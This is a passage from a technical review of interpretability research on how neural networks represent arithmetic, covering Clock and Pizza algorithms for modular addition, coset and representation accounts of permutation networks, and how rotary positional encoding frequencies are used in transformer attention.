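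Their derivation also predicts when sine waves would be the wrong choice. In the XOR task, the network compares two six-digit binary numbers and returns a 1 wherever their digits differ. Changing one input flips digits of the answer instead of shifting it along a line, so the shared eigenvectors are Hadamard patterns, lists of +1 and −1 whose sign depends on a chosen set of digits. Networks trained on XOR did develop neurons concentrated on single Hadamard patterns. An ordinary Fourier transform along token value would split many of these patterns across several frequencies, making a simple structure look complicated. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the approach of Nanda and colleagues to other group operations, describes Fourier transforms as "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task".

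Several practical difficulties of spectral analysis also disappear here. The list of tokens covers exactly one full circle, so every possible wave falls exactly on a frequency bin and there is no spectral leakage. The experimenter can run all $p^2$ inputs, so the spectrum has no sampling error. Each answer is correct for exactly $p$ input pairs, so uneven answer counts cannot create a spurious pattern.

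The task also has no preferred frequency when $p$ is prime. Riemenschneider and Frank point out that every addition remains correct if we renumber the inputs by $x \mapsto mx + \delta$ and the answers by $x \mapsto mx + 2\delta$, for any nonzero $m$. Multiplying all the numbers by 3, for instance, turns a wave of frequency 1 into one of frequency 3. Nothing in the addition problems favours either frequency, which fits the finding that different starting weights lead to different key frequencies.

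The same freedom also affected the bilingual networks. After training on addition alone, the networks used almost the same set of directions for answers in both languages, but the vectors for the same number in the two languages were unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015. The waves had captured how the numbers relate under addition without fixing which number was which. Training on the maximum task as well, which depends on the ordinary order of the numbers and so rules out every renumbering, raised the similarity to 0.843.

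Recurrent networks trained on modular addition have the same symmetric task, but a pretrained language model adding ordinary numbers does not. Ordinary numbers do not wrap around, small numbers are far more common in text than large ones, and decimal notation makes a period of 10 special before the model does any arithmetic.

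## Different algorithms with the same spectrum

A Fourier transform describes the values a function takes, and different procedures can produce the same values. Suppose each even number from 0 to 9 has the value 1 and each odd number has the value −1. One procedure looks the value up in a table of ten entries. Another starts with an arrow pointing right, gives it a half turn for each unit, and reads off its horizontal coordinate, $\cos(\pi n)$. Both produce the same alternating list, whose only nonzero Fourier coefficient is $X_5 = 10$, so deleting that frequency turns every value to zero in both cases. Editing the procedures distinguishes them. Changing the table's entry for 3 affects only 3, whereas adding a half turn at the third step reverses the sign for 3 and every larger number.

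Networks trained on modular addition pose the same problem. Nanda and colleagues found an algorithm that adds angles on a circle, but another network could have the same circles in its embeddings and use them in a different algorithm.

### Clock and Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had all its attention weights fixed at the same value, so attention could only add the two embeddings. The leading components of the embeddings were almost pure waves in both networks, so you could not tell from the embeddings alone that the networks worked differently.

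The Clock is the angle-adding algorithm of Nanda and colleagues, with score $Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ at each frequency. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. By the standard formulas for adding two cosines or two sines, their midpoint is

$$\cos\!\big(w_k\tfrac{a-b}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\!\big(w_k\tfrac{a+b}{2}\big),\ \sin\!\big(w_k\tfrac{a+b}{2}\big)\Big).$$

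On a clock face, where hours wrap around at 12, the pairs 12 and 2, 11 and 3, and 9 and 5 all add up to 2. The midpoint of 12 and 2 lies towards 1 o'clock, at 0.87 of the radius, and the midpoint of 11 and 3 lies in the same direction, at half the radius. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the opposite direction, towards 7 o'clock. All three midpoints are on the line through 1 and 7. Pairs with a different sum have midpoints on a different line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on.

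The midpoint's angle is half the one needed, and it may point to either end of the line. Absolute values solve both problems, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ stays within 0.17 of $\cos 2t$, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The resulting score is approximately

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \big|\cos\!\big(w_k\tfrac{a-b}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores zero. Zhong and colleagues prove that any linear combination of the four coordinates that is symmetric in $a$ and $b$ contains the factor $\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)$, so the factor appears in any network that starts by adding the embeddings.

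No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some pairs come close. Other frequencies help with these pairs, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. The fixed-attention network also had three weaker circles, each at double the frequency of a main one. Their scores are $-\cos(w_k(a-b))\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is close to the Clock's score when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. In a spectrum these circles would look like three more frequencies.

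Zhong and colleagues based their tests on the difference between the formulas. The Pizza score depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the same small change to either embedding has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. To test for this difference, they measured the cosine similarity between a score's gradients with respect to the two embeddings. A second measure, distance irrelevance, is the typical variation of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same $a-b$, divided by its variation over all pairs. A low value means that $a-b$ largely determines the score.

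| Test | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two gradients | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three embedding circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

When restricted to one circle, the fixed-attention network failed completely at particular values of $a-b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the network's scores. The Clock formula explained about 75 percent, which could easily have passed for a decent fit without the Pizza formula for comparison.

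Many networks fit neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers in the main experiments had circular embeddings by a strict standard, as did around 10 percent of the transformers with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

### One mechanism or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. They look at the inputs to the perceptron's neurons, before the ReLU, and model each as $\cos(w_k a + \varphi_1) + \cos(w_k b + \varphi_2)$. If the two phases are equal, this expands to

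$$(\cos w_k a + \cos w_k b)\cos\varphi - (\sin w_k a + \sin w_k b)\sin\varphi .$$

All the neurons at that frequency then depend on two numbers, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons depend on all four coordinates.

They ran PCA on a group of neurons with the same frequency in the trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two components explained over 99 percent of the variance, and the points filled a disc. They also trained 703 networks of each type. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons responded most strongly when $a$ was close to $b$, which indicates nearly equal phases. The phases varied much more widely in networks that received the two embeddings side by side, without attention. Zhong and colleagues' tests did not always distinguish the two kinds of transformer.

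This is good evidence that ordinary attention does less of the multiplication than the Clock account requires, but weaker evidence that the two algorithms are identical. The theorem behind the argument assumes the simple form of neuron above, which already excludes the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks contain an extra wave in $a+b$, and they describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. That fits the 113-number transformer, where Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads formed products at only two of the five key frequencies. The networks probably differ in how they divide the multiplication between attention and the perceptron.

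The false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$ that He and colleagues derived for squaring neurons come from the same source as the extra factor in the Pizza algorithm. Squaring produces $\cos^2(w_k(a-b)/2)$, where the Pizza algorithm has the absolute value of the same cosine.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all these networks at a more abstract level. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 uniquely determine a number from 0 to 90. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number is 10. You can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the one number that fits both results. The numbers with a given remainder modulo 7 form a coset, a shifted copy of a subgroup (here the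 multiples of 7).

A neuron with frequency 11 on the numbers 0 to 65 has a wave that repeats every six numbers, so its value depends only on the remainder modulo 6. Numbers that share a remainder form a coset. The numbers 0 to 66 have no such cosets because 67 is prime, but adding 6 moves the wave by 66/67 of a turn, so the neuron has nearly the same value at 0, 6, 12 and 18. McCracken and colleagues call a run of such numbers an approximate coset. In their account, each neuron favours answers in one approximate coset, and adding up the neurons' contributions across frequencies picks out the number that belongs to all the correct approximate cosets.

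They prove that a few random frequencies are enough. For modulus $n$, suppose the number of frequencies $m$ satisfies

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

Then, if each frequency contributes a cosine of amplitude 1, the right answer leads every other answer by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$. With $n=113$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, six frequencies suffice. If $n$ were ten times as large, eight would suffice.

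The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly as the logarithm of $n$, except in a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which used every frequency. Adding either trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful. This narrows down why the transformers trained on addition modulo 113 used three to five frequencies while the networks of He and colleagues used all 11, although McCracken and colleagues don't know why either addition reduces the number. With $n=66$, all the architectures also favoured frequencies that give exact cosets.

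The account is less useful for identifying a particular algorithm. An approximate coset may be very long, and a cosine is positive on about half of all numbers, so almost any neuron with a single frequency fits the account. McCracken and colleagues count both Clock and Pizza as implementations of the same abstract algorithm, so evidence for that abstract algorithm can't show which of the two a network uses.

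### Multiplying permutations

A similar dispute arose over networks that learn to combine permutations. There are 120 ways to reorder five items, and the network must predict the result of applying one reordering and then a second. Unlike in addition, the order of the two inputs matters.

*A Toy Model of Universality* interprets these networks through representations. A representation gives each permutation a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations with entries $\pm\sin w_k a$ and $\cos w_k a$, and each frequency gives a separate representation. Frequencies therefore generalise to representations that don't split into smaller ones, and a function on permutations has a spectrum over these representations. The proposed algorithm looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores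 each answer $c$ by the trace (sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$. For rotations, the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, twice the Clock's score.

In the main network of that study, nearly all the variance in the embeddings came from two representations: the sign, which is +1 for permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number, and the standard representation, which uses 4-by-4 matrices. The corresponding traces explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores. Deleting the standard representation of the product $ab$ from the neurons' activity raised the loss from $2.4\times10^{-6}$ to 7.55, while deleting the parts that depended on $a$ or $b$ alone did not raise it.

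Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found a different algorithm. In one of their examples, the first permutation moves item 5 to place $i$ and adds $2i-6$ to a neuron's input. The second moves whatever is in place $j$ to place 1 and adds $6-2j$. The total, $2(i-j)$, is zero exactly when the combined permutation moves item 5 to place 1. If $i=3$ and $j=2$, the total is 2, so the neuron fires and the output weights lower the scores of all answers that put item 5 in place 1. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative totals. Twenty-five such conditions, one for each pair of item and place, are enough to identify any permutation. The 24 permutations that move item 5 to place 1 form a coset, so the network can test membership of cosets instead of multiplying matrices.

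These neurons have a sparse spectrum because their response to the first permutation depends only on where item 5 goes, so five numbers specify it. One dimension of this five-dimensional space is the average, and the other four belong to the standard representation. No other representation can appear, whatever the five numbers are. Similarly, the odd-or-even table at the start of this section has power only at frequencies 0 and 5, as does any function that depends only on parity.

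Across 128 networks for five items and 100 for six, over 99 percent of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them at all. The output weights also fit the coset account. Their average correlation was 0.81 between neurons with the same coset, but about zero between neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type, even though such neurons often share a representation.

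Stander and colleagues also edited the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to 0 percent, while reversing both left it at 100 percent. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which they consider strong evidence that the networks use cosets. But He and colleagues made the same replacement in networks for addition modulo a prime, where there are no nontrivial cosets, and accuracy stayed perfect, so the test is less specific to cosets than it seems.

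### From an explanation to a guarantee

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts were right about individual neurons but incomplete about how the neurons work together. For permutations of five items, the matrices of the standard representation act on four-dimensional space and permute five evenly spaced vectors. Each neuron's input weights come from moving one of these vectors with the matrices and projecting the result onto a fixed direction. The weights are constant on cosets because the vector takes only five positions, and their spectrum is sparse because the matrices come from one representation. Constancy on cosets alone would also allow a nonzero average and, for many subgroups, several representations at once.

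Their account also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. Networks learn the standard representation much more often than a closely related one that also uses 4-by-4 matrices. The smallest set of permuted vectors for the related representation has ten members rather than five. A full circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so it needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

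To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into guarantees of accuracy. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and computes the margin by which the right answer outscores the others. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be right. A guarantee close to the true accuracy shows that the explanation leaves out little that affects the answers.

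Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. The coset account guaranteed 0 percent accuracy for every network. Their own account guaranteed 50.4 percent on average, with most networks either near 100 percent or at zero. Inspection showed that 55 of the networks had the predicted structure, and the average for these was 91.7 percent. The program took about a third of the time needed to run the network on every input. Because the program assumes the worst about everything an explanation leaves open, the zero doesn't refute the coset account, but it does show that the account leaves too much open to guarantee any accuracy. Wu and colleagues also repeated the edits of Stander and colleagues on a network where the coset explanation could not hold, and the results changed in the same direction as before. The original results therefore support the coset account only weakly, although different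 results could have refuted it.

### Modular polynomials

Several algorithms described so far share one sparse spectrum, but a simple algorithm can also have a spectrum without peaks. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on various operations modulo 97, usually with 30 percent of the possible pairs. The embeddings for addition had a few strong frequencies, while those for multiplication had all frequencies at about the same strength, mostly as cosines.

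They did not derive an algorithm for multiplication, but there is a candidate from number theory. The numbers 1 to 96 can be listed as successive powers of 5 modulo 97, starting 1, 5, 25, 28, 43. Multiplying any number by 5 moves it one place along this list, so multiplication modulo 97 becomes addition of places modulo 96. A network could then use the Clock or the Pizza on a circle in the new order. When the numbers are put back in their usual order, a cosine and sine along this list have exactly the same combined power at every frequency above zero. The flat spectrum may therefore come from an ordinary circular algorithm analysed with the numbers in the wrong order. One could check this by putting the embeddings in the new order before the transform.

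A transplant experiment supports this idea. Furuta and colleagues froze the middle layers of a network trained on addition and trained only new embeddings and output weights for multiplication. The network learned multiplication faster than one trained from scratch, and the reverse transplant worked too. We would expect this if both networks add positions on a circle and differ mainly in how they arrange the numbers. Failed transplants are harder to interpret, because layers from a subtraction network did not work even for subtraction.

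For $a^2+b^2$, the embeddings again had mostly cosines at many frequencies, but the output weights had only a few. Gromov's construction, which uses $\cos(w_k a^2)$ and $\sin(w_k a^2)$, predicts this pattern. The combined power of these two functions along $a$ is the same at every frequency, and both contain only cosines because $a$ and $-a$ have the same square. The output is still a plain wave in $c$. Similar embedding spectra can thus come from multiplying two numbers or from adding their squares.

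No clear pattern appeared for $a^2+ab+b^2$. Furuta and colleagues call this polynomial non-factorisable because it is not a power of $a+b$ or $a-b$, although modulo 97 it factors as $(a-35b)(a-61b)$. The network also failed to generalise from 30 percent of the pairs; it needed 80 percent. Since this network had not learned to compute the polynomial, we can infer little from the missing pattern about how a network would do so. A network trained on $a^2+b^2$ and $(a+b)^2$ at the same time did generalise from 30 percent.

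Deleting frequencies cannot distinguish between algorithms that use the same ones. Writing each candidate as a complete formula, including the phases, can show where they differ, such as in the Pizza algorithm's dependence on $a-b$. An intervention supports one candidate over another only if their formulas imply different results. If a formula matches the observed result, a guarantee like that of Wu and colleagues can then test whether it accounts for enough of the network to determine the network's answers.

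## Frequencies in positional encodings

Networks trained on modular addition learn their own frequencies, whereas a model's designers choose the frequencies in its positional encoding to give attention information about word order. We should therefore expect to find these frequencies inside the model, but we still need to know which of them a trained model uses, and for what.

### From added waves to rotations

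The original transformer adds a fixed vector to each token's embedding. In *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020), the formula for position $n$ consists of the pairs

$$\sin(\omega_j n),\quad \cos(\omega_j n),\qquad \omega_j = 10000^{-2j/d},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $j$ counts the pairs from 0. The dot product of the vectors for positions $m$ and $n$ is $\sum_j \cos(\omega_j(m-n))$, which depends only on the distance between them. Moving a fixed number of positions along the text also rotates each pair by a fixed angle, as *CAPE* (2021) points out. These properties need not survive inside attention, because the model adds the waves to the token's embedding and multiplies the sum by trained matrices. According to a survey, *Position Information in Transformers* (2021), the inventors got comparable results from position vectors learned in training.

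Rotary encoding makes the attention score depend on the distance between tokens. Each token produces a query vector and a key vector. The score between token $m$ and an earlier token $n$ is the dot product of $m$'s query and $n$'s key, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Rotary encoding splits both vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair in its plane, by an angle $m\theta$ for the query and $n\theta$ for the key, with a different $\theta$ for each pair.

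Suppose that before these turns the query's arrow has length $|q|$ and angle $\alpha$, and the key's arrow has length $|k|$ and angle $\beta$. Afterwards the angle between them is $\theta(m-n) + \alpha - \beta$. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so adding up the pairs gives

$$\text{score}(m,n) = \sum_f A_f \cos\big(\theta_f (m-n) + \varphi_f\big), \qquad A_f = |q_f|\,|k_f|, \quad \varphi_f = \alpha_f - \beta_f .$$

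For a given query and key, the score is a sum of cosine functions of the distance between the tokens. The designers fix the frequencies $\theta_f$, while the two tokens determine the amplitudes $A_f$ and phases $\varphi_f$. Models also divide the score by a constant. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression in *AdaRoPE*.

The usual frequencies are $\theta_f = b^{-2f/d}$ for $f = 0, \dots, d/2-1$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $b$ is called the base. With 128 dimensions and a base of 10,000, the first pair of dimensions turns one radian per token, so its period is $2\pi \approx 6.3$ tokens. Each later period is 15.5 percent longer than the one before. The last is $2\pi \cdot 10000^{126/128}$, or about 54,400 tokens.

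| Pair | Period in tokens, base 10,000 | Period in tokens, base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 17th | 63 | 167 |
| 33rd | 628 | 4,440 |
| 49th | 6,280 | 118,000 |
| 64th | 54,400 | 2,560,000 |

The base is the main setting that designers change. Google's Gemma 7B uses 10,000, and Meta raised it to 500,000 for Llama 3 (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024, *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*). With a base of 10,000, 14 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn in a context of 8,192 tokens, but every pair would complete at least two in a context of 128,000. Raising the base to 500,000 leaves 15 pairs that never complete a turn at the longer length, which roughly restores the original proportion.

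### Previous-token heads and the fastest frequencies

Su and colleagues, who introduced rotary encoding, argued that it helps by making attention fade with distance. This happens if all the phases $\varphi_f$ are zero, because the cosines then all peak at distance 0 and move out of phase as distance grows. But the phases depend on the query and key, which training can change. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes the score highest at that distance. For random Gaussian queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance.

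*Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* studied which frequencies Gemma 7B uses by measuring the lengths of the two-dimensional query and key vectors that the model rotates. Each head has 128 pairs of these vectors, one for each frequency. Pair $f$ can contribute at most $|q_f||k_f|$ to an attention score, so it cannot contribute much if its vectors are short. Averaged over ten Shakespeare quotations and the 16 heads in each layer, the vectors were much longer at the lowest frequencies than elsewhere. Only the first and last layers had noticeable length at the highest frequencies. The value vectors, which carry the information that attention copies and are not rotated, had no such pattern, which suggests that the rotation caused it. Llama 3.1 8B also had longer query and key vectors at low frequencies.

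In the first layer, two heads had unusually long high-frequency vectors. In one, each token attended to itself, and in the other, to the previous token, regardless of the words. A last-layer head in which each token attended to itself also relied mostly on the highest frequencies. Barbero and colleagues can't explain why a head that attends only to the current token would be useful, since the residual stream already carries that token's information forward.

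By the cosine formula, a head can attend to the previous token if every token has the same key and the query is chosen so that $\varphi_f = -\theta_f$. Each cosine then peaks at distance 1. With 128 dimensions and only the fastest frequency, the previous token scores 1, but the token seven places back scores 0.96 because the cosine has nearly completed a cycle, and the token 45 places back scores 0.9998. Adding frequencies widens these gaps. With the three fastest at equal amplitude, the previous token scores 3, its two neighbours 1.92 each, and the tokens 7 and 45 places back 1.21 and 1.91. Networks for modular addition combine frequencies for the same reason. Larger query and key vectors multiply all the gaps, so the softmax can put almost all its weight on the previous token.

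Slow frequencies are much worse at picking out a token by its position, because neighbouring tokens get almost the same score. Without any positional encoding, a single head can't do it at all. If a text starts with a special start token followed by the same word twice, both copies of the word have the same key, so they get equal attention and neither can receive more than half. This proof covers a head working alone on its inputs, but later layers can in principle recover position from the rule that tokens can't attend to later tokens.

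### Matching content over long distances

In a head that detects a particular word or kind of word, the attention score should depend on what the earlier token is, and as little as possible on how far back it is. Barbero and colleagues propose that Gemma uses its lowest frequencies for this. In many heads, they found narrow bands of these frequencies where the query and key components have large magnitudes.

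Barbero and colleagues describe a head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The head's high frequencies were active at apostrophes, and they believe a low-frequency band directs attention to the start token the rest of the time. This head depends on both a token's identity and its position, so labelling whole heads as positional or semantic is an oversimplification.

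Even the slowest pair turns a little with every token. Suppose the encoding has 128 dimensions and a base of 10,000, and a query and key match perfectly, so that $\varphi = 0$. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, the slowest pair contributes 99 percent of its maximum to the score. At 8,000 tokens it contributes 60 percent. At 13,600 tokens, a quarter turn, it contributes nothing, and beyond that a perfect match lowers the score.

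Barbero and colleagues prove that, in a long enough sequence, an attention head with one rotary frequency cannot reliably concentrate on its target token wherever that token is. The frequency is not a rational fraction of a full turn, so as the distance grows, the rotation comes arbitrarily close to every angle. Some positions therefore give the target a negative score, while others give another token a positive score. The theorem does not give the length at which this happens, and a head with many frequencies could stay reliable over much longer sequences. It does explain why a larger base, which slows the rotation, should help. With a base of 500,000, the slowest pair of dimensions would turn only about 18 degrees over 128,000 tokens.

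If the slow pairs match content, rotating them should be unnecessary. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training two-billion-parameter models from scratch with some pairs left unrotated. The table gives each model's perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on two datasets.

| Encoding | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs rotate, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All pairs rotate, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
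| Slowest quarter unrotated | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest quarter unrotated | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Slowest three quarters unrotated | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| No pairs rotate | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Leaving the slowest quarter of frequencies unrotated gave the best results, but improved perplexity by only 0.5 percent on Wiki and 0.01 percent on FlanV2. The FlanV2 difference is too small to interpret without repeated runs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also compared full and partial rotation in four models with different architectures. Partial rotation lowered training loss slightly in all four, by 0.006 to 0.012, but average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose in two models and fell in the other two.

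Together, these results are decent evidence that models don't need the slowest rotations at ordinary context lengths. They are weaker evidence about what a standard model does with the slowest-rotating pairs, because a model trained without those rotations can learn different queries and keys. Barbero and colleagues expected removing the rotations to help more in long contexts but didn't have the computing resources to test this.

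### Long arrows need not affect attention

The query and key norms in a frequency band (the lengths of the arrows) only set an upper limit on the band's contribution, so large norms don't show that the model uses the band. If the two arrows are perpendicular, the contribution is zero however long they are.

Slow pairs can add a large amount to the attention scores without affecting the attention weights, because the softmax gives the same weights when the same number is added to every score. Suppose the slow pairs add 50 to the scores of two earlier tokens, while the fast pairs add 1 to the first token's score and 4 to the second's. The second token then gets $e^3 \approx 20$ times as much attention as the first, entirely because of the fast pairs. This problem is especially likely at low frequencies. A slow pair's contribution changes little with distance, so if the keys of most tokens have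 a large component in common, the pair may add nearly the same amount to all their scores.

A better measure would be how much a band's contribution varies across the keys that compete for attention. An even better test would be to remove that variation in a trained model and check whether the attention weights and the output change. Barbero and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They note that the middle frequencies have small norms but might still play a role.

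The evidence is stronger for the positional heads because it includes more than norms. Their attention patterns are what one would expect from high frequencies, and Gemma's learned queries and keys closely resemble those in the proof. For the low frequencies, large norms and a few example heads leave more room for other explanations.

### Positional and symbolic heads

*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) replaces the informal labels "positional" and "symbolic" with definitions based on swapping tokens. A head behaves positionally on an input if rearranging the earlier tokens leaves the score at each position unchanged. It behaves symbolically if each token keeps its score wherever it moves.

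An attention head can be both positional and symbolic only if it gives every earlier token the same score. If token A moves from position 1 to position 2, where token B was, a symbolic head gives A the same score as before, and a positional head gives it B's old score. A head that is both must therefore give A and B equal scores. Urrutia and colleagues extend this to approximate cases. They average the squared changes in score over all rearrangements, once for departures from positional behaviour and once for departures from symbolic behaviour. The variance of the scores is at most the sum of these two averages.

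They applied these ideas to Gemma 2 2B with a prompt of 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. They swapped pairs of sentences and checked whether the average attention on each sentence stayed at the same position (positional) or moved with the words (symbolic). Heads in early layers were mostly positional, and heads in late layers mostly symbolic. They then treated each rotary pair as a separate small head. Low frequencies behaved symbolically and moderately high frequencies positionally, consistent with Barbero and colleagues' account.

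The highest frequencies scored well on both measures, meaning they spread attention almost evenly over the sentences. That seems to conflict with the finding that Gemma's sharpest positional heads use these frequencies. The method may explain part of the difference. Each sentence is about six tokens long, and the fastest wave has a period of 6.3 tokens, so averaging over a sentence removes nearly all of it. A previous-token head would also be hard to spot, because from the end of the prompt it attends to the question, not the sentences.

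The experiments that control which frequencies a model can use involve much smaller models, with one layer and one attention head. In the index task, the input is a list of symbols followed by a number $j$, and the model must return the symbol in position $j$. In the retrieval task, it must find the one earlier item that contains a given symbol. Urrutia and colleagues trained models with a single rotary frequency and varied that frequency. Models with a low frequency failed on the index task, and models with a high frequency failed on the retrieval task.

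For the index task, their hand-built solution scores position $i$ by $\cos(\theta(j-i))$. If $\theta$ exceeds $2\pi/n$ in a list of $n$ symbols, the wave repeats within the list and several positions can tie for the top score. If $\theta$ is very small, the neighbours score almost as much as the correct position. With $n=100$ and $\theta = \pi/100$, they score 0.9995 against 1 for the correct position, an even narrower margin than a single frequency gives in addition modulo 113. A low frequency can therefore solve the task in principle but still make training very hard. Accuracy was worst for answers in the middle of the list when the frequency was too low, and at the ends when it was too high for retrieval.

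A third task required the model to find the last occurrence of a repeated symbol, which depends on both content and position. No model with one frequency solved it, but models with one unrotated pair and one rotating pair did, as long as the rotation was not too fast. When two matches are equally good, a small positional contribution is enough to select one, so a band with modest norms can determine the answer.

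Controlling the frequency changes performance in these small models, and the tasks are simple enough to explain why. Urrutia and colleagues measured the behaviour of the large models but did not remove any frequencies from them. Because a head with 64 or 128 frequencies can combine them, unlike a head with only one, we can't infer from the small models which frequencies a large model depends on.

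### The width of a head's window

Wang, Zheng and colleagues study how a head's frequencies limit the range of positions it can pick out. Their task places one special token, the needle, among identical background tokens. A one-layer model must output yes if the needle lies in a window of width $W$ around a fixed position, and no otherwise. To do this with attention, the model must attend to the needle only when it is inside the window.

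A trained model with four rotary pairs and a window of 32 tokens relied mainly on the second pair. With the usual base of 10,000, that pair has a period of 63 tokens, so its cosine is positive for about 31 tokens at a stretch, almost exactly the width of the window. As the window widened from 1 token to 512, lower-frequency pairs contributed more.

Their theorem concerns the average frequency, weighted by amplitude:

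$$\mathcal M = \sum_f a_f \theta_f, \qquad a_f = \frac{A_f}{\sum_g A_g}.$$

Let $B$ be the width of a buffer on each side of the window where either answer is acceptable. Any model that solves the task must satisfy

$$\frac{C_1}{B+1} \;\le\; \mathcal M \;\le\; \frac{\pi}{W+1} + C_2\cdot\big[\theta_{\max} > \tfrac{\pi}{W+1}\big],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the inequality inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The constants depend on the context length, the required accuracy, and the queries and keys, but not on the window.

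The lower bound comes from a limit on how quickly the score can change. A wave $\cos(\theta x + \varphi)$ changes by at most $\theta$ per token, so the weighted sum of waves changes by at most $\mathcal M$ per token. The score must fall by some minimum amount across the buffer, and a narrower buffer requires a steeper fall. A head that separates neighbouring positions sharply therefore needs enough weight on high frequencies. Without positional encoding $\mathcal M$ is zero, so a one-layer model can't solve the task.

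The upper bound gives much less information about standard models. Their fastest frequency is 1 radian per token, which exceeds $\pi/(W+1)$ for any window wider than two tokens. The extra term $C_2$ then applies, even if the head gives that frequency no weight. So the theorem doesn't prove that wide windows require low frequencies, and the evidence for that half of the claim comes from the trained models. Both parts of the theorem cover a single layer, but a deep model can build a wide or narrow window over several layers.

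Wang, Zheng and colleagues also let each head in a language model learn its own frequencies and a scaling factor that sharpens or flattens its attention. In a model with 430 million parameters, both changes together lowered the training loss from 2.692 to 2.663. Learning the frequencies alone lowered it only to 2.683. Deeper layers tended to learn lower frequencies.

Another experiment comes closer to testing causally which heads depend on their frequencies. The researchers adapted a small pretrained model, SmolLM2-135M, to longer contexts by training only the frequencies and scaling factors. They then reset the frequencies of one head at a time to their starting values. Resetting most heads hardly changed the loss, but a few mattered noticeably more. The most sensitive was the head that most often attended to the text the model was copying. Training had mainly reshaped this head's middle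 and high frequencies, although a head that retrieves content over long distances might be expected to depend on the slowest ones. This suggests that retrieval in a real model depends on more than low frequencies that carry content. It doesn't refute the link between low frequencies and content, because even the largest effect was modest and the experiment measured the benefit of adjusting the frequencies, not the importance of each band.

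### Positions learned in training

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses learned positional encodings instead of designed frequencies. It adds a trained vector for each position to the token's embedding (*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, 2026). The smallest version has 1,024 of these vectors, each with 768 coordinates, and training could in principle have produced any arrangement of them.

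Yedidia, in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, applied PCA to the positional embeddings. In the smallest model, three components explained about 90 percent of the variance, and the positions formed a helix. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models examined, including five trained at Stanford, had a clear helix, while OpenAI's largest had a much less regular one. The first position was always an outlier, and in OpenAI's models roughly the first 100 positions followed a somewhat different curve from the rest.

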